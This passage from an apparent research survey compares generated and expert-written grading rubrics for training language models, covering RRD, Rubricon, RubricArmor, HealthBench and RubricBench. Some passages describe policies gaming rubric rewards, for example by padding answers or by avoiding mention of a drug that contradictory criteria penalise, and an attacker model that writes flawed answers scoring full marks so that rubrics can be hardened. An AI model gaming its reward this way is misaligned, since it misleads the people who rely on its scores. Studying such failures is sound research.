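Narrow criteria tend to overlap, which limits how much they add. Shen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability that a rubric favours the wrong response. In the simplest case, all $m$ criteria are equally informative and the errors of any two have the same correlation $\rho$. The number of criteria then affects the bound only through

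$$m_{\text{effective}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Twenty criteria whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.9 criteria with uncorrelated errors, and adding more with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.

RRD therefore gives overlapping criteria less weight. It estimates the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the criteria's scores and sets the weights in proportion to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. For example, if two criteria have a correlation of 0.8, a third is unrelated to both, and all three have equal variance, the weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1. The overlapping pair's share of the total falls from 67% to 60%. The correction is mild, since even two nearly identical criteria would together keep 1.4 times the weight of one independent criterion.

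RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 73.3%, from 42.9% with rubrics written from the prompt alone. Most of that improvement came from showing the generator sample responses, which alone raised accuracy to 66.8%. With RRD, accuracy was 72.4% when all the samples came from Gemini but only 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, so Gemini's responses probably gave the generator some of the correct answers. To that extent, they served as reference answers that had not been checked.

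Training with RRD also raised Qwen3-4B's score on BiGGen Bench, a test of general abilities, from 77.9% to 82.8%. Training with rubrics written in one step from sample responses raised it to 79.2%. Shen and colleagues report that the training reward rose by up to 160% with RRD and by only 10% to 20% with earlier kinds of rubric. That comparison is not very informative, because a policy's reward depends on which rubrics score it.

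### Rubricon and the strong–weak edge

Rubricon, by Tkachenko and colleagues, turns RRD's filter into a measurement and uses it throughout. The procedure starts with five responses from a stronger model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The generator writes five draft rubrics in separate calls. It sees the prompt, the stronger model's responses and any expert material that exists. For HealthBench it saw a human-written example response, so those rubrics were not reference-free. A judge then checks all eight responses against every criterion, three times each. The *strong–weak edge* of a criterion $c$ is the difference between two pass rates:

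$$e(c) = p_{\text{strong}}(c) - p_{\text{weak}}(c)$$

Rubricon selects the draft whose criteria have the highest average edge and then extends it in four steps:

- It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- It breaks the prompt into separate requirements and adds criteria for any that the rubric misses.
- A model writes deliberately bad responses that the rubric might overlook. A reviewer who has not seen the rubric lists their defects, and these become criteria.
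- A model writes a response intended to meet every criterion. A reviewer lists what is still missing, and this becomes criteria too.

Pruning then removes every criterion with an edge below −0.10. It also removes criteria that a language model flags as "shallow", meaning that an evasive or weak response could satisfy them. The additions and the pruning then run a second time.

This example uses invented verdicts to show how the edge would work for three criteria on the warfarin and ibuprofen question. The stronger model's five responses receive 15 verdicts on each criterion, and the weaker model's three responses receive 9.

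| Criterion | Strong: yes out of 15 | Weak: yes out of 9 | Edge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 12 (0.80) | 1 (0.11) | +0.69 | kept |
| Uses plain language | 13 (0.87) | 8 (0.89) | −0.02 | kept |
| Says that the answer does not replace seeing a doctor | 6 (0.40) | 7 (0.78) | −0.38 | pruned |

The weaker model adds the disclaimer more often, so Rubricon treats the third criterion as favoring the wrong model. It keeps the second criterion, but only narrowly. If the judge had said yes once more for the weaker model, that model's pass rate would be 1.00, the edge would be −0.13, and the criterion would be dropped. Repeating each verdict three times adds little protection, because the judge gave the same answer on 97% of criteria when Tkachenko and colleagues tested it repeatedly, so the weaker model's pass rate effectively rests on three responses.

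One real example shows pruning at its best. A user wrote that a friend had eaten peanuts, had a swollen throat and was struggling to breathe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded that this *is* anaphylaxis, and Gemini 2.5 Flash that it *could be*. Both said to call an ambulance, and the physicians' rubric gave Claude's response the higher score. As criteria were added, Rubricon gained one against stating with certainty that the condition is or is not anaphylaxis, which helped put Gemini's response ahead. Pruning removed that criterion along with six others, and Claude's response led again.

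The other six criteria were "shallow", including one that penalized inventing details of the friend's medical history. Tkachenko and colleagues note that every sample response met three of the removed criteria, and argue that listing every conceivable fault is impractical. That makes sense for comparing finished models, but a policy in training keeps changing and might start inventing such details if other criteria reward thoroughness. A criterion that made no difference at the start would then be useful.

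Tkachenko and colleagues report that Rubricon's rubrics agree with expert rubrics more closely than RRD's do, and that they train a somewhat better policy.

### What the edge assumes

Both Rubricon and RRD use a model's general ability as evidence about individual criteria. This works only if the stronger model is better on the given prompt and in the respect that the criterion tests. Tkachenko and colleagues point out that the weaker model is unlikely to give the better response if the models are chosen well. But a response can be better overall and still worse in one respect. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or well-judged uncertainty. They recommend turning it off in such domains, checking it against several strong models or exempting the affected criteria.

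If GPT-5.1 answers the warfarin question in 600 words and the smaller model answers it in 150, a criterion that requires fewer than 200 words would have an edge of −1. Rubricon would delete it even if most users wanted a short answer. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If GPT-5.1 always uses headings and the smaller model never does, a criterion that requires headings has an edge of +1 and makes its draft more likely to be selected. The edge doesn't separate the stronger model's strengths from its habits. Rubrics selected this way could therefore favour long, elaborate answers, like the ones that the policy trained by Mahmoud and colleagues learned to write.

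Choosing two models that are far apart in ability makes the first assumption more likely to hold, but it also makes the test easier to pass. Many broad criteria will distinguish GPT-5.1's responses from those of a model with 8 billion parameters but may not distinguish between two good responses, which is what matters most in training according to Zhang and colleagues. Rubricon's fourth kind of addition partly addresses this, because it comes from looking for omissions in a response written to meet every criterion.

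### Testing a rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* and *Rubrics on Trial*, two papers from 2026 with the same first author, test rubrics on responses written for that purpose.

In RubricArmor, the method of Yang and colleagues, an attacker model tries to write a bad response that earns full marks. For example, if the rubric for a question about the capital of France only checks for Paris, the attacker can answer that Paris is the capital and is in Asia. The attack succeeds only if the judge awards full marks and a separate quality judge confirms a serious defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

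Rubricon also writes bad responses to find gaps, but RubricArmor checks that the rubric wrongly rewards each one and that the repair works. On nine sets of response pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better response 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written from the prompt alone. The average was 72.8% when the method wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric, so the attacks account for much of the gain. One model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, serves as the attacker, the quality judge and the repairer. If it doesn't recognize a medical error, the attack fails and the rubric stays the same. Each repair also fixes one defect, and a response could add many other false claims about Paris.

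RubricArmor looks for missing criteria, whereas *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a proposed criterion belongs in the rubric. The rubric starts empty, and a model proposes adding a criterion or splitting an existing one. Another model writes a response that meets the new criterion, then edits the response as little as possible so that it no longer does. The criterion is accepted only if a comparator model, which decides which of two responses is better, picks the version that meets it.

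That test alone is too easy to pass, so a criterion must also pass a second one. In the paper's example, a question asks which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires checking the options in at least two separate steps. Editing those steps out of a response leaves only the answer "C", which is obviously worse, so the criterion passes the first test. For the second test, a model writes the best response it can that violates the criterion. Here it writes that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Adding a second step doesn't improve this response, so the method rejects the criterion.

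Reading the criteria is a poor substitute for such tests. The researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from HealthBench and asked language models which version was better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the original 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics' wording, but 91% of the time when it compared responses written to satisfy them. For Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the figures were 15% and 76%.

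These tests avoid the main weakness of the strong–weak edge because they compare two versions of the same response, so it does not matter which model is stronger in general. But their results depend on how the comparator judges responses. If it tends to choose longer ones, a criterion that only makes responses longer could pass both tests.

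## How do experts write rubrics, and how good are they?

Several of the training experiments described so far report final scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, so those results are only as reliable as the physicians' rubrics. Expert rubrics are mostly sound, but they contain more errors than you would expect from their reputation as a gold standard.

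### Who writes the criteria

HealthBench drew on 262 physicians. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the rubric scores the model's reply. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan in *JHealthBench-L* and describe the format. Each criterion has a description, a number of points and one of five labels: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. Points are positive for what a good reply should contain and negative for errors and safety risks. The scoring formula is the same as DR Tulu's.

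*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) recruited 182 law and finance professionals. The lawyers all had a law degree, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years of experience. They wrote questions like those they or their clients would ask, and then a rubric for each. To weight a criterion, the expert picked one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that level's range. Critically important criteria got 8 to 10 points, for example, and slightly detrimental ones got −1 to −3. A second expert edited the rubric, and software checked that the criteria followed the project's rules.

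One of those rules is that a criterion should test exactly one thing, which is hard to stick to. In a published example about keeping a bank liquid during a market shock, one criterion gives 10 points for stating all four steps on a list, and a response that states only three gets no points.

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. Its scientists generally had a PhD from one of the world's top 100 universities, and its bankers and consultants had usually spent at least two years at a leading firm. The project banned the use of language models at every stage of writing. The experts had to justify each criterion, and a reviewer then recommended keeping or improving it. Reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of high standards, but it also means that qualified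 people's first drafts often needed improvement.

| Dataset | Prompts | Criteria per prompt (average) | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 10 | Medicine |
| PRBench | 1,100 | 18 | Law and finance |
| ProfBench | 80 | 31 | Science and business |
| ComplexConstraints (public part) | 75 | 21 | Writing, scheduling and other office tasks |

### Writing a rubric for training

HealthBench, PRBench and ProfBench are tests. The data company Surge AI built ComplexConstraints for both testing and training, and *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* describes how its experts worked.

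Before writing any criteria, the author reads several models' responses to the prompt and states in their own words what the user wants and why. Suppose a user wants to get better at Spanish, and the same message contains a fluent summary of a Spanish-language article on economics. Someone who took the request literally might write criteria that reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Those criteria would misgrade some responses in a test, and in training they would teach the policy to ignore the evidence that this user already reads Spanish well.

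The author also writes a reference response and drafts the rubric against it. A second expert then reviews the work independently, and a senior reviewer settles any disagreement. Because these rubrics also start from a single good answer, they could inherit its particular choices, as generated rubrics can. The second expert should catch this, but a reviewer who has just read a rubric may find its choices more natural than they are.

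The usual advice is to split criteria as finely as possible, but Surge AI's team aims for the smallest unit that still means something, because very small units can reward confident mistakes. Suppose the dosing item in the bicarbonate question were split into three criteria: (1) the response gives a dose in milliequivalents, (2) it says that the dose is for the first four hours, and (3) the dose is about 150. A response that recommends the dangerous 780 mEq over four hours would meet two of the three. With a single criterion for the whole recommendation, it would get no credit. The PRBench criterion about four steps has the opposite problem, because it combines steps that are each useful without the others.

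### Checking that the judge understands

Surge AI's rubric writers also test each criterion on the judge. They grade the reference response by hand and check that the judge gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, they look for an ambiguity in the criterion and rewrite it. Then they edit the response so that the correct verdict flips, and check that the judge's verdict flips too.

The first check is easy to pass because the author wrote the rubric against the reference response, which therefore meets most of the criteria. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would agree with the author nearly every time. Detecting such a judge requires the second check, which uses an edited response that should fail.

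One criterion for a poem was to "avoid alliteration". The judge flagged "his heart", since both words begin with *h*. The author narrowed the criterion to poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial *stressed* consonant sounds. "His" is normally unstressed, so the phrase no longer counted, and the judge gave the right verdict in both directions. Other problems led to general rules, such as including the correct answer in any factual criterion so that the judge doesn't have to supply it.

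The flip test shows that the judge reads a criterion as its author meant it, but not that the criterion is right. "Recommends about 150 mEq" would pass easily even if 150 were the wrong dose, because the judge would detect a change in the number. *Rubrics on Trial* comes closer to testing whether the criterion is right, because it checks whether such an edit makes the response worse. The two tests would work well together. A 4-billion-parameter policy improved after training on the ComplexConstraints rubrics, but Surge AI's team did not measure how much each step of the procedure contributed.

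### How often experts agree on a grade

Researchers usually measure agreement between experts by having them grade the same response with the same rubric. The standard statistic, kappa, is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether a reply met a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. The published figures therefore imply a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only about 0.36.

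| Dataset | What the experts graded | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 29,511 cases, using 34 shared criteria | about 0.36 |
| JHealthBench-L | 911 verdicts on replies to Japanese consultations | 0.51 |
| PRBench | Responses to 101 tasks | 0.59 |
| ProfBench | 1,127 verdicts | 0.91 |

The figures are only roughly comparable, but the range is too wide to be explained by differences in method. Much of the range probably comes from how the criteria are worded. The HealthBench figure covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, and these require judgement. Physicians disagreed most (30% of cases) on criteria about whether a reply should have sought more context. Many ProfBench criteria contain the answer, such as a pH of 9.05 ± 0.05, so an expert only has to look for it in the response. Physicians may well agree more on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations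 than on its shared ones.

Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient graders would not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared two groups of physicians and found a similar pattern. The groups' sharpest disagreements were often about replies that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. A policy in training probably writes many such replies.

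Clearer prompts may help a little. In HealthBench, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times higher when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously phrased, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, which suggests that physicians can agree on how a reply should handle an open question. PRBench and ProfBench had already taken steps to make prompts clearer. In PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues encouraged experts to state the legal jurisdiction in their questions. ProfBench's prompts average about 2,000 characters, partly so that a rubric is less likely to penalize a reasonable alternative approach.

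### Would two experts write the same rubric?

Two experts who agree on grades might still have chosen different criteria. PRBench, ProfBench and ComplexConstraints can't be used to check this, because in each, one expert writes the rubric and others review it, so there is no second, independent rubric to compare. Hisada and colleagues considered having several physicians write criteria separately but decided against it because of the cost and the risk of inconsistent rubrics.

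This gap is serious because a generated rubric that shares only half of its criteria with a physician's could be a failure, or it could agree with that rubric as much as a second physician's would.

The closest substitute comes from PRBench, where experts reviewed criteria for tasks they had not written and judged 93.9% of them accurate, well constructed and relevant. At that rate, a typical rubric of 16 or 17 criteria contains about one that another expert would reject. But accepting a criterion is much easier than thinking of it, so two lawyers could each approve everything in the other's rubric even if the rubrics had little in common.

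The Japanese adaptation suggests that rubrics depend considerably on their authors' circumstances. About a third of its criteria (335 of 1,022) differ from the originals because of Japanese medicines, guidelines or institutions. One criterion, worth 9 points, required a reply about chest pain to give Brazilian emergency numbers, since the original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese. After a plain translation into Japanese, none of 54 replies met it. When the criterion was changed to require Japan's emergency number (119), 48 of the same replies met it. Physicians in Brazil and Japan would presumably agree about calling an ambulance, but their criteria would differ.

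### Mistakes in the criteria

Hisada's team checked 79 conversations and found that more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics and were unrelated to translation or to Japan. These problems included duplicates, incomplete sentences and medical claims with weak evidence. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, apparently because someone had reversed the sign.

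In another rubric, one criterion awarded 7 points for advising that a medication be stopped, and another deducted 10 for the same advice. Hisada and colleagues say such contradictions arise because several physicians contributed criteria and nobody reconciled them. In training, a reply that advised stopping the drug would score a net −3, while a reply that didn't mention the drug would score 0. The policy would learn not to mention it, which neither criterion was meant to encourage.

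ProfBench has problems too, despite its careful review. When Tkachenko and colleagues chose expert rubrics to test Rubricon against, they dropped all of ProfBench's chemistry tasks because of vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision.

A published chemistry task shows how a precise rubric can still give credit for a wrong answer. The task is to add sodium hydroxide to a mixture of acetic and formic acid. One part asks for the volume that brings the pH to 7.0, and another asks for the volume that neutralizes both acids. For the first part, the rubric accepts 0.11938 litres, give or take 0.001. Neutralizing both acids takes exactly 0.12 litres, because the mixture contains 0.06 moles of acid and the hydroxide solution has 0.5 moles per litre. A student who wrongly assumes that a neutralized mixture must have a pH of 7 would answer 0.12 to both parts and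 get full credit for the first, because 0.12 is within the tolerance. The same rubric gives the pH at that volume as 9.05.

Any two graders would agree that 0.12 is within the range. High agreement like that which Wang and colleagues report is therefore good evidence that criteria are clear, but very little evidence that they are correct.

### Are the criteria based on evidence?

*GAPS* (2025), which proposes generating medical rubrics from clinical guidelines, criticizes HealthBench because people chose and weighted its criteria without transparently explaining their choices or formally linking them to medical evidence. This is a fair complaint about documentation, but it doesn't show that the criteria are wrong.

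*Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, checked the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional against guidelines. This related benchmark is built on clinicians' own chats with a model. After setting aside 150 criteria on non-medical matters such as formatting, the paper found a supporting passage in a guideline for 881 of the remaining 985, or 89%. The guideline did not address the criterion in 67 cases and contradicted it in 28. A language model did the matching, with an estimated error rate of up to 3%. Since contradictions also make up about 3% of the clinical criteria, their true number is uncertain. Still, physicians mostly seem to write criteria that guidelines support, even when they don't cite any.

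*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a more recent project, linked its criteria to evidence as they were written. Seven specialists wrote the criteria, three other clinicians checked the evidence for them, and two more settled disputes. The specialists matched their wording to the strength of the evidence, so "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" were separate requirements, and they made sure that no medical claim counted twice. This approach addresses some of the faults that Hisada's team found in HealthBench, but it needs more people for each rubric.

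### What physicians leave out

Correct criteria can still miss a dangerous mistake. In the error-insertion tests by Farrow and colleagues, HealthBench's rubrics separated the original replies from the altered ones with a score of only 0.599, where 0.5 is chance. The original reply scored higher than the altered one most of the time for only three of the 13 types of error. HealthBench Professional's rubrics were close to chance, probably in part because they average about two criteria per question.

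Clinicians who reviewed a sample of these errors judged that about 80% could change the diagnosis or treatment. The clinicians were especially consistent about wrong doses and thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics were worst at catching. Criteria written for the particular question did better than criteria shared across questions (0.61 against 0.54), but neither did well.

Expert rubrics may also require too much. Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's own human-written responses do not score highly under its rubrics, so they treated the responses as examples and not as ideal answers. The responses may be poor, or the rubrics may reward more content than a doctor would normally put into one reply. In the Japanese version, 43% of criteria concern completeness and 7% concern communication, and in ProfBench 3% concern style. If the rubrics do reward too much content,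 training on them could also produce longer answers than physicians would give, much like the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues saw with generated rubrics. To find out which explanation is right, physicians would need to compare the human-written responses with high-scoring ones without seeing the rubric.

### Experts editing a model's draft

Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review and improve generated rubrics, and say this still takes much less time than writing them from scratch. The Japanese project recorded such editing in detail. GPT-5.5, with web search, proposed a Japanese version of every criterion and cited sources. A specialist could then accept the proposal, keep a plain translation, rewrite the criterion or delete it. Specialists accepted 80.7% of the proposals, though some of these only rephrased the translation, and rewrote 4.4% of the criteria.

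Two other physicians then reviewed the criteria without knowing where each came from. At least one of them objected to 5.0% of the model's accepted proposals, 6.7% of the specialists' rewrites and 14.1% of the plain translations. There were only 45 rewrites, so the small difference between the first two rates is not meaningful.

GPT-5.5 tended to add conditions, which made its substantive proposals about 15% longer than the translations. Only the physicians removed redundant criteria, split compound ones and changed the points. The model also made some mistakes that were easy to overlook, such as replacing a service that doesn't exist in Japan with the name of a Japanese institution.

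This is encouraging for drafting rubrics with a model, but the task was easier than writing a rubric from scratch because HealthBench's physicians had already decided what each rubric should cover. The specialists also saw the model's proposal before choosing, so although they accepted four-fifths of the proposals, they might not have come up with the same criteria themselves.

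## How closely do generated rubrics agree with human ones?

Researchers compare a generated rubric with a human one in three main ways. They look for matching criteria, check whether the two rubrics rank several responses alike, or check how often each rubric picks the response people prefer. These measures can give very different results for the same rubrics. Ranking matters most for training because GRPO rewards a response for scoring higher than the others in its group.

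### RubricBench

The largest gap between generated and human rubrics appears in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 pairs of responses for which people's preferences were already known. *RubricBench* draws on three existing collections and keeps only hard pairs. A pair qualified if the instruction had several requirements, including unstated ones, if judging it meant checking the reasoning as well as the final answer, or if the worse response looked better on the surface, for example because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. About 37% of the pairs are general chat, 48% are coding or science, and the rest test instruction following and safety.

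Nine annotators, some of them PhD students in computer science, wrote the human rubrics from the instructions alone. Two annotators worked on each instruction independently, and a senior reviewer merged their drafts, keeping only the criteria that both supported. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. A rubric might include a criterion that the instruction implies but doesn't mention, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

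Each judge then chose between the responses under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The judge and its settings stayed the same, so only the rubric changed.

| Judge | Human rubric | Own rubric | No rubric | Human minus own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3% | 58.0% | 56.4% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9% | 57.8% | 38.8% | 27.1 |
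| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7% | 56.4% | 52.0% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9% | 54.6% | 51.5% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5% | 60.4% | 57.3% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4% | 46.7% | 40.2% | 26.7 |

Guessing would give 50%. The judges' own rubrics helped DeepSeek-v3.2 a lot but improved the other six judges by only 2 to 7 points. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points for every judge, and stronger models did not close this gap.

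The judges' inability to apply a good rubric doesn't explain this. Two people judged 100 of the pairs and chose the preferred response 92% of the time with human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. On the same pairs, Gemini chose it 83% of the time with human rubrics and 54% with its own. Nobody judged these pairs without a rubric, so it is unclear whether the generated rubrics misled people or just failed to help them.

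Safety pairs show the largest difference. As the judge, Gemini-3-Flash got 25.3% of them right with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human rubrics, which often required the response to refuse. But these pairs are only 7% of the benchmark, and without them the gap for this judge would still be about 24 points.

### How many criteria match?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves, matching human criteria against those generated by five methods that prompt a model to write a rubric. In the table, recall is the share of human criteria that match at least one generated criterion, and the unmatched share is the share of generated criteria that match no human criterion.

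| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Unmatched share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubrics prompt | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval, which had the highest recall, starts from general criteria that people wrote. The other four methods recovered between a quarter and a half of the human criteria.

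The paper calls the unmatched share a "hallucination rate", which is misleading because an unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong. Much of the unmatched share arises because the generated rubrics are longer than the human ones. If a human rubric has five criteria and a generated rubric has fifteen, including exact copies of all five, the generated rubric has perfect recall but an unmatched share of 67%. The human rubrics were short by design, since the reviewer removed anything non-essential.

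The matching rule is also strict. Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses, so a criterion requiring a detailed explanation doesn't match one requiring the explanation to mention a particular concept. A language model made these decisions, and human annotators agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200.

In a separate analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated from 1 to 5 how necessary each criterion was for its instruction. It gave the lowest rating, meant for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of human ones. Generated rubrics therefore contain more useless criteria, but the share is far below 70%. The ratings may be biased, though, since a language model may find the same things necessary as the model that wrote the rubric.

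Recall is harder to explain away, but again the team doesn't report how many criteria two people would share. They could have measured this, since two annotators drafted a rubric for every instruction.

Measured agreement can depend heavily on what counts as a match. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) compared generated rubrics with physicians' rubrics for 105 HealthBench conversations. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of generated criteria that match, was about 0.5 when a model rated how similar the criteria were, and as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to logically imply the other.

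A score that gives partial credit for similarity can look moderate even when few criteria are equivalent. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) had a small model rate the similarity of each generated criterion to each human one from 0 to 9, and kept the best match for each. On 300 HealthBench conversations, rubrics that Qwen3-14B wrote from the conversation alone scored 0.52 out of 1. Seeing physicians' rubrics apparently helped a little. The score rose to 0.55 when the prompt included their rubrics for 20 random conversations, and to 0.57 when it included rubrics for 20 similar ones.

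Fine-tuning the generator on physicians' rubrics brought its wording closer to theirs but did not make it check more of the same things. A measure of shared words rose from 0.23 to 0.31, while similarity in meaning fell from 0.52 to 0.48.

### Were the pairs unfair to generated rubrics?

RubricBench deliberately includes pairs in which length, formatting or a confident tone points to the wrong response. This explains how DeepSeek-v3.2 could do worse than chance without a rubric. TICK's checklists favoured the better response in 75 of Zhou and Tan's 100 ordinary pairs. On RubricBench, they did so 45% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 50% with DeepSeek-v3.2. The models and the treatment of ties differ, but the choice of pairs probably accounts for most of the drop.

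The selection of pairs may also have put models at a more specific disadvantage. For some pairs, the team had judge models write an evaluation and kept examples with at least two distinct reasoning errors. If the errors were the judges' own, language models tend to reason badly about these pairs, and a similar model is likely to have the same problem when writing a rubric. The team did not select pairs on which human annotators reason badly, so the 27-point gap is probably larger than it would be on typical pairs.

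On the other hand, typical pairs may be too easy a test for a reward. Training pushes a policy toward responses that score well, and long, confident, nicely formatted answers are among the first to appear. A rubric that doesn't separate these answers from better ones could do real damage, even if an ordinary collection rarely pairs the two.

The human rubrics would have an unfair advantage if the people who wrote them knew which response was preferred. The annotators drafted the criteria without seeing the responses, so preference labels would have been no use to them. But the paper doesn't say whether the senior reviewer could see the responses or labels, or whether the annotators also helped select the pairs. The team later tested the rubrics on held-out responses to check that the criteria separated good responses from bad ones. If the team revised the criteria after this test, the final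 rubrics reflect those held-out responses as well as the instruction, though apparently not the responses in the benchmark.

Annotators who knew the benchmark's purpose might also have looked harder for hidden requirements, while the generators were not told it. 92% accuracy is also strikingly high for people using rubrics whose writers had seen neither response. None of this shows that the labels leaked, and a leak large enough to explain the whole gap seems unlikely. New annotators could settle the question by writing rubrics for a sample of the instructions without knowing the benchmark's purpose.

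All of the generated rubrics in the main comparison were written without a reference answer. This made the comparison fair, since the annotators had no reference answer either, but the result doesn't apply directly to reference-guided rubrics like those of Gunjal and colleagues. They separately tested how well judges of different sizes agreed with preferences between responses. Agreement was highest when judges used rubrics written from a reference answer. Rubrics written without one helped less but still led to better agreement than rating with no rubric.

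More elaborate reference-free methods still make many errors on RubricBench. Tkachenko and colleagues report that Rubricon's rubrics, which GPT-5.1 wrote with the help of sample responses, identified the preferred response in 59.8% of the 1,760 comparisons (out of 3,441) where the two scores differed by more than 0.10. If accuracy on the rest were 50%, overall accuracy would be about 55%, close to the 54.6% that GPT-5.1 reached in the table above with a rubric it wrote in one step. Rubricon's lead over the next-best method was half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

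### Ranking several responses

Tkachenko and colleagues also compared rankings. They scored eight responses to each prompt, from models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a generated rubric and an expert one. For $n$ responses without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of response $i$. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

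| Dataset | Prompts | Expert material for the generator | Best single draft | Rubricon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (shopping, food and other consumer questions) | 80 | none | 0.352 | 0.385 |
| HealthBench | 1,704 | example response | 0.339 | 0.388 |
| ProfBench | 28 | none | 0.345 | 0.424 |
| PRBench | 656 | step-by-step reasoning | 0.421 | 0.516 |

The average rank correlation for Rubricon was 0.428. For example, if an expert rubric ranked eight responses from 1 to 8 and a generated rubric ranked the same responses 5, 1, 2, 7, 3, 8, 4 and 6, the squared differences would add up to 48, giving a correlation of 0.43. The two rubrics would put 19 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order, compared with an average of 14 by chance. But the response the expert rubric ranked first would come fifth, so in training it could easily get a below-average reward.

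The highest correlation is on PRBench, where the generator saw an expert's reasoning about the task. That reasoning may not be the reason, since the datasets differ in many other ways. A comparison within datasets is more informative. A generator trained by other researchers received either the prompt alone or the prompt with sample responses and any expert material. The extra material raised its correlation from 0.23 to 0.35 on PRBench and from 0.17 to 0.28 on HealthBench. The correlation also rose on ACE, which has no expert material, so sample responses alone can help. It fell on ProfBench, but that result is uncertain because it rests on only 28 prompts.

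Correlations also depend on which responses researchers compare. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 700 prompts with expert rubrics and eight models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. Seven general-purpose models wrote rubrics from the prompts alone, and the resulting rankings had correlations of between 0.28 and 0.43 with the expert rankings. Among only the three responses that the expert rubric scored highest, the correlations fell to between 0.04 and 0.17.

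Part of this fall in agreement is statistical, because any two measures agree less when the things they score are close in quality. But the responses in a training group are often close in quality too, since they all come from the same policy. A correlation over models of very different ability therefore probably overstates how well a generated rubric would rank those responses. The rubric is least reliable among the best responses, where, according to *Chasing the Tail*, mistakes matter most.

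Chen, Li and colleagues then trained a generator without any human labels. The generator writes several rubrics for a prompt, and a fixed model writes one answer guided by each rubric. The generator gets a higher reward for a rubric if the resulting answer also scores well on the other rubrics. With 8 billion parameters, the generator reached a correlation of 0.45 over all eight responses and 0.21 over the top three, slightly better than GPT-5.2 on both. The method can't correct an omission that all the rubrics share, because the reward depends only on what those rubrics include.

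Dhole reports a correlation of 0.545 for the rubrics written with similar conversations as examples. This is higher than Rubricon's 0.388 on HealthBench, but the two figures measure different things. Dhole scored one physician-written response for each of 300 conversations and correlated the scores across conversations. A high correlation means that responses that score well under one rubric tend to score well under the other. The two rubrics could still rank several answers to a single question differently, and training depends on that ranking.

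### Why similar rubrics can rank responses differently

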